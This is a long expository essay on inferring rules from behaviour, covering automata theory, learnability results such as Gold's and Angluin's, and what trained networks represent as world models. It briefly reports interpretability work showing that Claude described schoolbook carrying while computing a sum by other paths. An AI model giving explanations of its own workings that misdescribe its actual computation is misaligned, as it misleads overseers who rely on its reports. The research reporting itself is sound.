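# Inferring a system's rules from its behaviour, and telling what a model has learned

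## The problem of an unknown game

To infer a system's rules from its behaviour, an observer watches what the system does and tries to state the rules that would produce it. Physicists do this with nature, and researchers do it with trained neural networks, whose rules nobody wrote down. These researchers must also work out what the network has learned about its subject. In *Six Easy Pieces*, the physicist Richard Feynman (2011) compared physics to watching the gods play a great chess game. The spectators don't know the rules and may only watch, but if they watch long enough they catch on to a few of the rules, which are what Feynman means by fundamental physics.

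A spectator who has never heard of chess doesn't know the rules, that the pieces come in six kinds, or that a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can turn into another kind. The spectator also has to guess what counts as a move. "One piece moves per turn" seems right until a player castles, moving the king and a rook together. Castling is legal only if neither piece has moved before, so two boards that look identical can permit different moves.

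An observer who knew every rule would still not be able to explain the play. Feynman points out that chess is easy to learn, but that it is often very hard to see why a player chose a particular move. A record of games mixes the effects of the rules with those of the players' reasons, because every move in it is both legal and chosen.

Feynman gives three ways for the spectators to test a guessed rule when most positions are too complicated to follow. They can find a corner of the board with only a few pieces in it and predict exactly what will happen there. They can check a coarser consequence of the rule, such as that a bishop which moves only along diagonals stays on one colour however many moves the spectators missed. Or they can check whether the play makes rough sense, for instance whether a strong player is gathering pieces around the king to protect it. The bishop test can work for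 a long time and then fail, because the original bishop was captured and a pawn was promoted to a bishop on the other colour. Feynman also acknowledges that physicists sometimes go beyond watching and arrange the simple corner themselves.

### The counting game

Chess is too large to reason about exactly, so a much smaller unknown game is useful. The counting game has two moves, a and b. The player makes them one at a time in any order, and may stop exactly when the number of a's played so far is a multiple of three. Zero counts as a multiple, so the player may stop before moving. An observer sees the letters and, at each point, whether the player may stop, but sees no counter and isn't told that the rule involves the number three.

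| Moves so far | Number of a's | Remainder after dividing by three | May the player stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| a | 1 | 1 | no |
| ab | 1 | 1 | no |
| aba | 2 | 2 | no |
| abaa | 3 | 0 | yes |
| abaab | 3 | 0 | yes |

Stopping is not allowed after a or after aba, so an observer sees no difference between these two histories, or sequences of moves so far. Adding another a reveals a difference, because stopping is allowed after abaa but not after aa. The two histories therefore led to different states. A state is whatever an observer must know about a history to predict everything the system can do next, and it can be defined exactly in terms of classes of histories. The counting game has three states, the remainders 0, 1 and 2. In chess, the state includes the board and some facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved.

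A game's rules specify which moves each state allows and which state follows each move. In the counting game, a changes the state r to (r + 1) mod 3, b leaves r unchanged, and the player may stop when r = 0. Here "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. The game belongs to a standard family. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) defines the mod n counter semiautomaton, whose states and inputs are both the numbers from 0 to n − 1. It adds each input to its state and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. A semiautomaton has states and transitions but no outputs, so the counting game is this machine with n = 3, a as the input 1, b as the input 0, and an added signal that is on in state 0.

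The rules determine when a player may stop, but whether the player does so depends on their policy, which is their way of choosing moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history and the task to a probability for each action. One player might stop at the third *a* and another might always play on to the ninth. Both obey the same rules, but an observer who saw only where the games ended would form quite different ideas of those rules depending on which player they watched. Many real systems are harder to work out. In Zhu's general formulation, the next state depends partly on chance, and the observer may receive only partial information about the current one.

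### A network that learns from the game

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units, called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that each connection has a strength, called a weight, and that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Training, rather than the programmers, determines what the units in the middle layers respond to. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with every input.

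Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, a kind of network well suited to sequences. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in the sequence and updates that list at each layer. Its attention mechanism controls how much each position uses information from the others. In a transformer that predicts what comes next, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

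Such a network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next item. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the item that did follow. For the counting game, the items are a, b and a stop sign, and the training data are finished games such as "a, b, a, a, stop". A network that has learned the game well gives the stop sign a probability close to zero after aba. The training examples don't include the count, so if the network keeps one, it learned to do so during training.

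The data also reflect players' choices. If nobody in the records ever stops at three a's, the best prediction there gives the stop sign almost no chance, even though stopping is legal. A next-item predictor learns what players do, and the rules affect what it learns only by shaping how they play.

Language models learn in the same way from enormous amounts of text, with words or pieces of words as the items. This first stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It starts from the pre-trained weights, so either stage can influence a fine-tuned model's answers.

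The counting game is small but not trivial for a transformer. *Rational Transductors* (2026) includes a proof that transformers with a fixed number of layers and "hard" attention cannot count modulo k correctly on inputs of every length. Hard attention is a simplification in which each position reads only from the highest-scoring positions, whereas working transformers blend information from many. The theorem therefore does not show that a real network must fail on games of ordinary length, but it is a reason to ask whether a network with a perfect record on short games has learned the rule or a method that fails on longer ones.

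### Three questions about a trained model

Once a model has learned from a domain, three questions need separate answers. What are the rules of the domain? What version of those rules, if any, does the model contain? What steps does the model use to compute its answers?

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) distinguish between the world, the data that come from it, and the network that processes those data. They illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the data are what the robot's camera picks up, and the network's model of the room, if it has one, is something like a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The floor plan leaves out almost everything about the room but can still be enough for the robot to navigate.

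Correct answers do not show that a model contains the rules. A programmer could write a table that lists every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves with the resulting board, and the table would predict every board perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their view rests partly on intuition, and researchers who test trained models by their outputs use a different criterion. But it also has a practical basis. Players can fill nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so the table is feasible. Nobody could build one for chess, and a partial table gives no board for a sequence it does not list. Much of the dispute over what networks learn is about those unlisted cases.

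Even when a model's answers are right, they don't establish how it computes them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on a shuffling task. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects, and the network has to give the objects' order after each one. The three-object version includes the counting game. If a rotates the objects by one place and b leaves them alone, the objects are back in their starting order exactly when the number of a's is a multiple of three.

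The networks learned one of two methods. Some merged neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up through the layers. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then picked out the right one from the remaining half by similar merging. Training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could end with different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any network followed the objects one step at a time, as a person would. Both kinds of network were accurate on sequences of up to roughly the training length, 100 rearrangements, but the networks that only merged generally did better on longer ones. Li, Guo and Andreas identified the methods from internal tests whose results match what each method would produce. They treat such matches as necessary but not sufficient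 evidence of a method, so the true computations may be messier.

### Watching, questioning and looking inside

What an observer can find out depends on their access. In passive observation, somebody else chooses the examples. Suppose that no game on record contains more than three a's. The records then fit the true rule of the counting game and the rule "stop after no a's or after exactly three" equally well, and more records of the same sort will not distinguish the two.

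An observer who can choose the moves plays six a's and sees whether stopping is possible. An input chosen to see how the system responds is called a query. This one eliminates the false rule, but it would not eliminate a rule that differs from the true one only after a hundred a's. Software testers call the ability to make such queries black-box access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the user inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the inner workings.

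Looking inside a network adds evidence that its outputs may not provide. In a network trained on the counting game, a researcher can search the activations for something that distinguishes the three remainders, usually with a probe, a small predictor that learns to read a chosen quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can overwrite the activations for remainder 1 with those for remainder 2 and check whether the network now permits stopping one "a" sooner.

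Asking a model how it works is still a form of questioning, and the answer can be wrong. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traces how a version of its language model Claude added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked for its method, Claude described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic without any such guide. Inspection also had limits, since the tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it showed may have been an artefact of the tools.

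### What "world model" means

People usually call a model's version of its domain a world model, though they use the term in several senses. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Programmers wrote such models into early AI programs by hand. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. The idea returned with neural networks that could learn from data.

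The term "world model" has no agreed definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that a video generator that makes realistic footage may be called a world model even if it cannot predict what an action would change, while a compact model that supports good planning may seem too narrow to qualify. Standards of success therefore differ too. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that vision researchers may judge a world model by how its images look, while researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) ask whether it improves performance on a task.

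Two narrower senses of "world model" matter more for an unknown game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for something that, given a state and an action, approximates the probability of each possible next state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that a network represent the current state in a form that some simple function can read from its activations, so their definition leaves out the effects of actions. A network trained on the counting game could meet it if a probe recovers the remainder. The definition used by Richens and colleagues also requires capturing that an *a* takes remainder 2 back to 0, but this could be evident from an agent's choices, without examining the network's activations.

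Here a world model is a model's own version, in any form, of the states and rules of its domain. It may be partial or wrong. A network that wrongly treats the fourth "a" as the end of the cycle still has a world model of the counting game.

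## When two systems count as behaving the same

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that nobody will ever try. Their internal workings can differ. An engineering lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows two machines that always respond the same way, though one has two internal states and the other has five. The lecturer sees no practical difference between them, because an engineer can swap one for the other.

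An observer can apply the same test to two histories of a single system. This lets the observer define a state without looking inside the system.

### States seen from outside

A continuation of a history is any further sequence of moves, including no moves at all. Two histories, u and v, lead to the same state if every continuation gets the same responses after u as after v. A single continuation that gets different responses shows that the states differ. In chess, for example, castling may be legal after u but not after v. The state excludes facts that can no longer affect the responses, such as whether White's rooks have moved once White's king has moved.

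In the counting game, the response is whether the player may stop. Three short histories and three continuations give this table:

| History | Stop at once? | Stop after one more a? | Stop after two more a's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | no |
| a | no | no | yes |
| aa | no | yes | no |

No two rows match, so the game has at least three states. It also has no more than three. If the numbers of a's in two histories leave the same remainder when divided by 3, they still do after any continuation, because it adds the same number of a's to both. The player may therefore stop after both or after neither. The only possible remainders are 0, 1 and 2, so the infinitely many histories fall into three classes.

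An observer could fill in the table just by playing, but the proof that there are no further states used the rule, which the observer doesn't have.

### The smallest machine

The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that these classes are the states of the smallest machine with the same behaviour. A machine here has a finite set of states, a starting state, one next state for each move, and a yes-or-no response in each state. They showed that such a machine can reproduce a system if and only if the system's histories fall into finitely many classes. Any two smallest machines for the same system are identical except for the names of their states.

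The machine has one state for each class and starts in the class of the empty history. A move x takes the class of a history u to the class of u followed by x. This rule is consistent because two histories in the same class are still in the same class after x. If some continuation w separated them after x, then x followed by w would separate the original histories, but no continuation separates two histories in the same class. Each state gives the response that all its histories share.

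If two histories bring a machine to the same internal state, it behaves the same way after both. A machine with fewer states than there are classes must put histories from different classes into one state, so it will get some continuation wrong.

Suppose a rival machine has exactly as many states as there are classes. The histories that lead to any one of its states all belong to the same class, and the numbers match, so each state pairs with a different class. Its starting state pairs with the class of the empty history, and its moves and responses match those of the machine built from the classes. The two machines therefore differ only in the names of their states. For the counting game, the machine built from the classes is a ring of three states, where *a* moves to the next state and *b* leaves the state unchanged.

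Some games need a machine with infinitely many states. If the player may stop only when the numbers of a's and b's are equal, the histories a, aa, aaa and so on all lead to different states, because each needs a different number of b's before the player may stop. The smallest machine also may not be unique if machines can be nondeterministic, meaning that one move can have several possible next states and the machine responds yes if any path leads to a yes. Two such machines can behave the same and be equally small but have different structures.

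### What complete behaviour leaves open

An observer who knew the counting game's response to every possible sequence could write down the three-state ring, but couldn't tell whether the system was built that way. A device that counts a's in cycles of six, and permits stopping at 0 and 3, gives the same responses with twice as many states. Behaviour doesn't determine the names of the states either. A researcher who looks inside a network trained on the game has no reason to expect a quantity labelled "remainder 2", and has to find whatever represents that remainder.

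Whether speed counts as part of behaviour is also open. One program might keep a running remainder while another rereads the whole history before each response and gets slower as the game goes on. If they give the same responses, they are equivalent unless the observer counts response time as part of the output. Even at equal speed, one program could cycle through three states while another stores the full total and divides by three. Whether this difference matters depends on what someone means by learning the rule.

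### What a finite test can settle

Real observers see only some of a system's behaviour. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer imagines a box with a light and two buttons, 0 and 1. After an hour of pressing, 1 seems to turn the light on and 0 seems to turn it off. A two-state machine would produce these results, but so would a larger one that breaks this pattern only when somebody presses 1 four times in a row.

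Edward Moore proved in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* that for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, there is another machine that would give the same results but behave differently in some other experiment.

An upper limit on the number of states changes this. Suppose two machines have m and n states. Sort all m + n states into two groups by their present response, then split the groups in rounds, by their responses one move later, two moves later and so on. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. There can't be more groups than states, so at most m + n − 2 rounds produce a split. So if the two machines ever respond differently, they do so within m + n − 2 moves of the start.

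For a machine with at most K states, the lecturer recommends trying every sequence of K moves from the start. This visits every state but doesn't always show where each state leads. Take a one-button machine with at most three states that responds yes, no, yes, yes after zero, one, two and three presses. It might repeat "yes, no, yes" forever, or it might stay on yes, and the observer needs a fourth press to find out which. Sequences of 2K − 2 moves are always enough, since both the true machine and any other candidate have at most K states.

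A variant of the counting game follows the usual rule until the hundredth a, after which the player may never stop. Its smallest machine has 101 states. Each count from 0 to 99 needs its own state, because each leaves a different number of a's before the last legal stop, and a single state covers everything later. The true game and the variant first differ at 102 a's. An observer who has tried every sequence of up to 101 moves has no evidence for either over the other, though they may prefer the true game's three-state machine because it is simpler.

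If the observer knows that the system has at most ten states, any rival to the three-state machine must differ from it within 3 + 10 − 2 = 11 moves. An observer who tries all 2,048 sequences of eleven moves, noting the response at every step, eliminates every rival. If the limit is 101 states, the observer must try sequences of 102 moves, the length at which the variant departs from the rule, and there are about 5 × 10³⁰ of them. A single run of 102 a's exposes this variant, but another machine within the same limit could break the rule only after one particular string of ninety a's and b's. Methods for learning a machine by queries need far fewer tests, but they too need outside help to find a hidden string of this kind.

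A device with k bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ states, but this limit is often weak. Seven bits already allow 128 states, more than the variant needs.

These tests also assume that the observer can return the system to its starting state. Moore showed what can happen otherwise, even to an observer who has the machine's complete plan and lacks only its current state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates his result: there is a machine in which some experiment distinguishes any two states, but no experiment can always determine which state the machine started in. This four-state machine has the property:

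| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1. Pressing 0 turns the light on, which rules out state 2, but state 3 would have led to the same next state. Pressing 1 leaves the light off, which rules out state 3, but state 2 would have led to the same next state. Either press destroys the evidence that the other would have provided. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which concerns an electron's position and velocity. Moore also proved that when all n states are distinguishable, an experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 moves can determine the machine's final state. A researcher who can restart a trained network before each test avoids losing evidence in this way.

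### Observers with limited reach

An observer who can make only 101 moves cannot tell the counting game from its variant. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) builds such limits into the definition of a state. The systems it studies involve chance and are only partly visible, and the observer is a controller, a small automatic player with a fixed amount of memory that acts for a fixed number of steps. Two histories of equal length are equivalent for a family of controllers if every controller in the family would face the same probabilities of future observations after either history.

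Nixon proved that merging equivalent histories gives a system that reproduces everything the family of controllers can observe. This system has the fewest classes of any history-based system that does so, and it is unique up to renaming. As in the older theorem, the proof relies on equivalent histories remaining equivalent after the same further observation. With a smaller family of controllers, more histories may merge, and any that merged under the larger family stay merged.

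The number of states therefore depends on the observer. Nixon calculated it for Tiger, a standard planning problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the player can listen for an unreliable clue or open a door. Over four steps there are 31 possible observation histories. Controllers with one unit of memory and a clock, which lets them follow a different rule at each step, can distinguish 16 classes of these histories. Without the clock they can distinguish only 11, but adding a second unit of memory raises this to 16. Over ten steps there are 2,047 histories, and the one-unit controllers can distinguish 1,024 classes with a clock and 56 without.

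A controller without a clock can compensate by choosing actions at random. Nixon constructed a system with two actions, A and B, and two histories that can be told apart only by using both actions. A one-unit controller that always chooses A or always chooses B can't distinguish them, but a controller that flips a coin at each step can, because it sometimes mixes the two.

The merged system is exact for goals that depend only on what the controller observes and does. Nixon gives no such guarantee for goals that depend on the hidden state, such as which door has the tiger behind it. The computation needed to find the classes with Nixon's exact procedure also grows exponentially with the number of steps. On ten-step Tiger, planning took about twenty minutes with the merged system and about a second with the original.

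### What code adds to queries

An observer may also be able to make unlimited moves but have limited computing time, and it then matters whether they have the system's code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a 2001 paper) studies programs that rewrite other programs to make them unintelligible without changing what they compute. Ideally, an efficient observer could learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't also learn by querying the program. Barak and colleagues proved that no rewriting method achieves this for every program.

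The proof begins with two programs that contain the same two secret strings, α and β, each made of k random bits. Program C returns β on input α and zeros on any other input. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send queries will almost certainly get only zeros from both programs, because each guess at α has one chance in 2ᵏ of being right, and getting a 1 from D requires giving it a program that returns β on α. So they almost certainly can't tell C from a program that always returns zeros.

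Someone with the code gives C to D and gets a 1. They don't have to understand either program, and rewriting C more obscurely makes no difference, because D's answer depends only on what C computes.

Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one, with an extra input bit to choose between them. This construction doesn't work directly for circuits, which take inputs of fixed length, because C's code may be too long to give to D. In their circuit version, D provides the bits of α in encrypted form and performs logical operations on encrypted bits, so a person with the code can work through C's calculation without seeing α. If the result decrypts to β, D outputs α. Another component returns D's code when given α, and the person can then reconstruct the whole original program. An efficient observer limited to queries has only a negligible probability of doing this.

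The fact the code reveals here is still about behaviour. In principle, it could be identified from a complete table of the circuit's inputs and outputs, but that table would be far too large to compile.

The result for circuits holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, the result holds even for shallow circuits whose units compare a sum with a threshold, much as simple artificial neurons do. So limiting a system's depth doesn't rule out the gap. But Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and proving that such circuits exist gives no reason to think that any particular trained network's behaviour is hidden in this way.

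The proof also doesn't show that code always reveals how its author solved the problem. Barak and colleagues describe a method that replaces each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size would become identical, removing every trace of their different methods, although finding the replacement could take impractically long. Having the code also gives no advantage when an observer can learn the function exactly from queries, because the observer can then write a program for it.

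## What watching alone can establish

An observer who can't see a system's code or choose its inputs must work with whatever examples turn up. Suppose every available record of the counting game contains fewer than three a's. The rule "the player may stop only if they have played no a" fits all of them because, like the true rule, it allows stopping at zero a's and forbids it at one or two. The two rules first disagree at the third a.

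Bayes' rule describes how each record should change an observer's beliefs. A hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of seeing that record if the hypothesis were true. The starting probabilities below are arbitrary, and the table includes a third rule that also fits the short records.

| The player may stop | At the outset | After any number of records with fewer than three a's | After abaa, where the player may stop |
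|---|---|---|---|
| only if they have played no a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| at any multiple of three a's | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| after no a's or exactly three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All three rules predict the short records equally well, so even a million of them leave the observer's probabilities unchanged. A single longer record eliminates the most probable rule. The odds between the remaining two stay at three to one, so the observer's preference between them comes entirely from the probabilities assigned at the start.

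The observer may see only finished games and not know where else the player could have stopped. The absence of longer games can count as evidence, but only under some assumption about the players. Suppose a player stops half the time when stopping is legal and otherwise picks a or b with equal chance. Under the true rule, two thirds of this player's finished games contain no a. Under the "no a" rule, all of them contain no a, because a game with an a in it can never end. Ten finished games without an a therefore multiply the odds in favour of the false rule by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58. If the player always stops at the first opportunity, every game is empty and the odds do not change.

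### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what an observer can learn from legal examples without assuming anything about who picks them. He studied languages, which he treated as sets of strings, such as the set of legal finished games. The examples may come in any order, with repeats, and the only guarantee is that each legal string appears eventually. The observer guesses a language after every example. They identify the language in the limit if, from some point on, their guess is correct and never changes, though they need not know when they have reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single method identifies every language in it, whatever the order of the examples.

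Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the argument in a general form that fits the counting game well. Imagine capped versions of the game, in which the player may stop at multiples of three but never after more than three a's, or six, or nine, and so on. Each version permits every finished game that the previous one does, and some more. Together they permit exactly what the uncapped game does. No method can learn the whole class, because an opponent who picks the examples can defeat any observer:

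1. The opponent shows games from the version capped at three until the observer guesses that version. If the observer never does, the opponent goes on to show all of its games, and the observer has failed to learn it.
2. After a correct guess, the opponent starts adding games with six a's. Everything shown so far is also legal in the version capped at six, so the observer has no ground for complaint. The opponent continues until the observer guesses that version.
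3. The opponent moves on to nine, twelve and so on, taking care that every legal game of the uncapped version appears sooner or later.
4. If the observer sticks at some stage, the opponent stays there for ever, and the observer has failed to learn that capped version.
5. If the observer never sticks, they change their guess infinitely often. But they have then watched a complete list of the uncapped game without settling on it.

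Gold showed that the class of all finite languages can no longer be learned from positive examples alone once a single infinite language is added to it, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) report in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. If we treat a game's legal move sequences as a language, the finite-state games include every finite language and some infinite ones, so no method can learn every finite-state game from legal examples alone.

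Johnson wrote partly to correct cognitive scientists who had misread the theorem. It depends on how the candidate languages are nested, not on how complicated any one of them is. Any single language is trivially learnable by an observer who always guesses it. The proof also covers every learner, biased or not, whatever its preferences or memory. An observer who prefers the simplest machine will get the uncapped game right and every capped version wrong, because no legal finished game can contradict the uncapped rule. One who prefers the tightest cap that fits will get every capped version right but never settle on the uncapped one.

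Examples of illegal strings remove the difficulty. If every string eventually appears with a label saying whether it is legal, the observer can list all finite-state machines and always guess the first one that fits the labels so far. Each wrong machine listed before the right one eventually mislabels a string, and the observer rejects it. The spectator who sees at every point whether the player may stop gets labels of this kind, but still depends on the players to visit every history.

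### When legal examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a class of languages is learnable exactly when every language L in it has a telltale, a finite set of strings from L that are not all contained in any language in the class that is a proper subset of L. Once the observer has seen the telltale, guessing L can't be an overestimate.

The condition is necessary because an observer who learns L must settle on it after finitely many examples. If a smaller language in the class also contained those examples, the observer would settle on L even when the smaller language was the correct one, and no legal example would correct the mistake. The uncapped counting game has no telltale among its capped versions, because any finite set of finished games has a largest number of a's, and a version capped at that number permits the whole set.

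Now suppose the observer knows instead that the player may stop only at multiples of some whole number k, but not what k is. The single game aaa is a telltale for k = 3, because the smaller candidates, such as multiples of six or nine, all forbid it. The observer can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers of a's seen so far, and will eventually be right for every k. The uncapped game is the same in both cases, so whether watching can identify it depends on which other games the observer considers possible.

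A computer must also be able to find the telltales. Angluin's method needs a procedure that lists every member of each telltale, though it needn't indicate when the list is complete. The learner guesses the first language that contains all the examples and whose telltale members listed so far have all appeared among them. It may guess too large a language for a while. Lange and colleagues describe a class of languages that can be learned only by methods that sometimes do this.

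### Playing legally without knowing the rules

An observer who can't identify the rules may still be able to follow them. In every version of the counting game, capped or uncapped, adding a b to the end of a legal finished game gives another legal finished game. An observer who has seen one example can therefore keep producing new ones indefinitely without learning anything about the cap.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that an observer can always learn to produce new legal strings in the following setting. The observer has a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, each containing infinitely many strings, and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. As in Gold's setting, the observer sees legal examples in an order chosen by an opponent, but now has to produce a new legal string at each step. For every such list,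 some method makes only finitely many mistakes.

The method ignores candidates that the examples contradict. It calls a remaining candidate critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it in the list. The true language eventually becomes critical, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain it lacks some legal string and is ruled out when that string appears. From then on, every critical candidate further down the list lies inside the true language. After t examples, the observer takes the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs a new string from it. Once t is large enough, that candidate is either the true language or part of it, so the output is legal, although the observer never finds out which of the two it is using.

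The drawback is that the candidate in use may be a smaller and smaller part of the true language, just as the observer who adds b's never tries a game with more a's. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces acceptable outputs of only a few kinds. Their theorem means that an unbroken run of legal outputs is poor evidence that a model has identified the rules, though it doesn't describe how any actual language model works.

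An observer who knows a limit on the machine's size can recover some of the lost breadth. The limit leaves finitely many candidates, so an observer with unlimited memory can identify the right one by listing smaller languages before larger ones and guessing the first that fits the strings seen so far. In *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked how much memory this takes when the machine has at most s states and k possible moves. They found that an observer whose memory grows only polynomially in s and k can settle on a machine that produces no illegal strings and omits only legal strings of at most 2s − 2 moves, or four moves when s is three.

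Getting the short strings right as well takes memory that grows exponentially with s. Flammarion and colleagues proved this by treating the learner's memory as a message. One person encodes a long text in the choice of examples, then passes only the learner's memory to a second person, who can recover any chosen letter of the text from the learner's eventual guess. The memory must therefore be large enough to hold the whole text.

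### Enough information, too little computing power

So far the observer has had unlimited time to think. Probably approximately correct learning, a different branch of learning theory, gives the observer random labelled examples and asks for a predictor that is usually accurate on new ones. Learning a finite-state machine to this standard takes surprisingly little data. With ten states and two moves, there are at most about 10²³ machines. A machine that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.99 chance of fitting each random example, so after 5,800 examples the chance that any such machine still fits them all is below 1%. The observer can therefore pick any machine that fits.

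Gold showed that finding the smallest machine consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard, as *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) notes, so a fast general method would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. The difficulty remains even for an observer who only wants good predictions and will accept any kind of predictor. Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a fast method for learning such a predictor could be used to break well-known encryption systems.

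Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message, so an attacker can make any number of labelled examples, with the encrypted message as the input and one bit of the original as the label. Kearns and Valiant arranged the inputs so that a finite-state machine of moderate size could decrypt the message. An efficient learner for such machines would therefore decrypt messages without the key, whatever form its predictor took. The examples contain enough information to determine the answer, so the obstacle is computation. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) extends the hardness result to inputs drawn uniformly at random, under its own cryptographic assumption.

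These results concern worst-case machines. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, November 2026) proves that typical machines are easier to learn. Its machines have n states and two moves, with a randomly chosen next state for each state and move. The learner sees random sequences of moves, all of the same length, each labelled only with the machine's response at the end. For all but a vanishing fraction of these machines, an efficient method predicts the labels of new random sequences of that length to any desired accuracy.

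To tell hidden states apart, the method must compare how two different continuations would turn out from the same state, but each example shows only one. Averages over many examples mix pairs of runs that are in the same state with pairs that are in different states. In a random machine, two runs that receive the same moves tend to merge into the same state, and the pairs that haven't merged contribute to the average in nearly the same proportions from one history length to the next. Subtracting a suitably weighted average at one length from the average at the next therefore cancels most of their contribution. This step relies on merging, so it would fail on a counting game with a long cycle, where two different counts stay different whatever moves both runs receive.

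"Efficient" here means only that the resources needed grow as a fixed power of n. For a simplified version of the method that uses sequences of n moves, Cheng's bound on the size of the first batch of examples grows roughly as n to the power 573,722. The theorem shows that cryptographic hardness isn't typical of random machines, but it doesn't provide a method anyone could run.

### Grue and the appeal to simplicity

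If two rules agree on everything an observer has seen so far, neither more computing power nor more records of the same kind will help the observer choose between them. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this problem affects even ordinary generalisations. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

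Goodman's argument starts from the premise that every emerald examined so far has been green. By the definition of grue, every one of them has also been grue. If instances support a generalisation simply by being instances of it, then the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined after 2100. So a generalisation's logical form and its instances together can't determine which prediction the evidence supports.

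It is tempting to object that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman's answer was to define "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of grue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, and would complain that *our* word mentions a date. Goodman himself preferred "green" because people have a long record of using it in predictions, which he called entrenchment. (Saul Kripke later raised a related puzzle about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another.)

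In the counting game, the variant that forbids stopping from the hundredth a onwards is the equivalent of grue. Most people would reject it as needlessly complicated, and this objection can be made precise. Under the minimum description length principle, the observer picks the hypothesis that minimises the total bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data with its help. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, keeps every computer program that reproduces the data and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. If the exception at the hundredth a takes 20 more bits to write, the variant starts with about a millionth of the true rule's weight. Solomonoff also proved that if the data come from any computable process, the total expected squared error of the theory's predictions stays finite however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so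 people approximate it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, however. In a language with a built-in command for the variant, the variant is the shorter program and the ordinary rule needs the extra bits. If the data favour one hypothesis, enough data will outweigh the choice of language, because program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. But until a game runs long enough to separate the counting game from its variant, which of the two counts as simpler depends on the language chosen.

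A more practical defence is that people can check whether something is green without knowing the date, whereas they need the date to check whether it is grue. That seems a good reason for people to prefer "green", but it depends on human eyesight, not on the emeralds already examined. Any learner that generalises needs some preference of this kind, which researchers call its inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture and the training method, and it may not match a person's idea of what is simple.

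### The rules of a Roman board game

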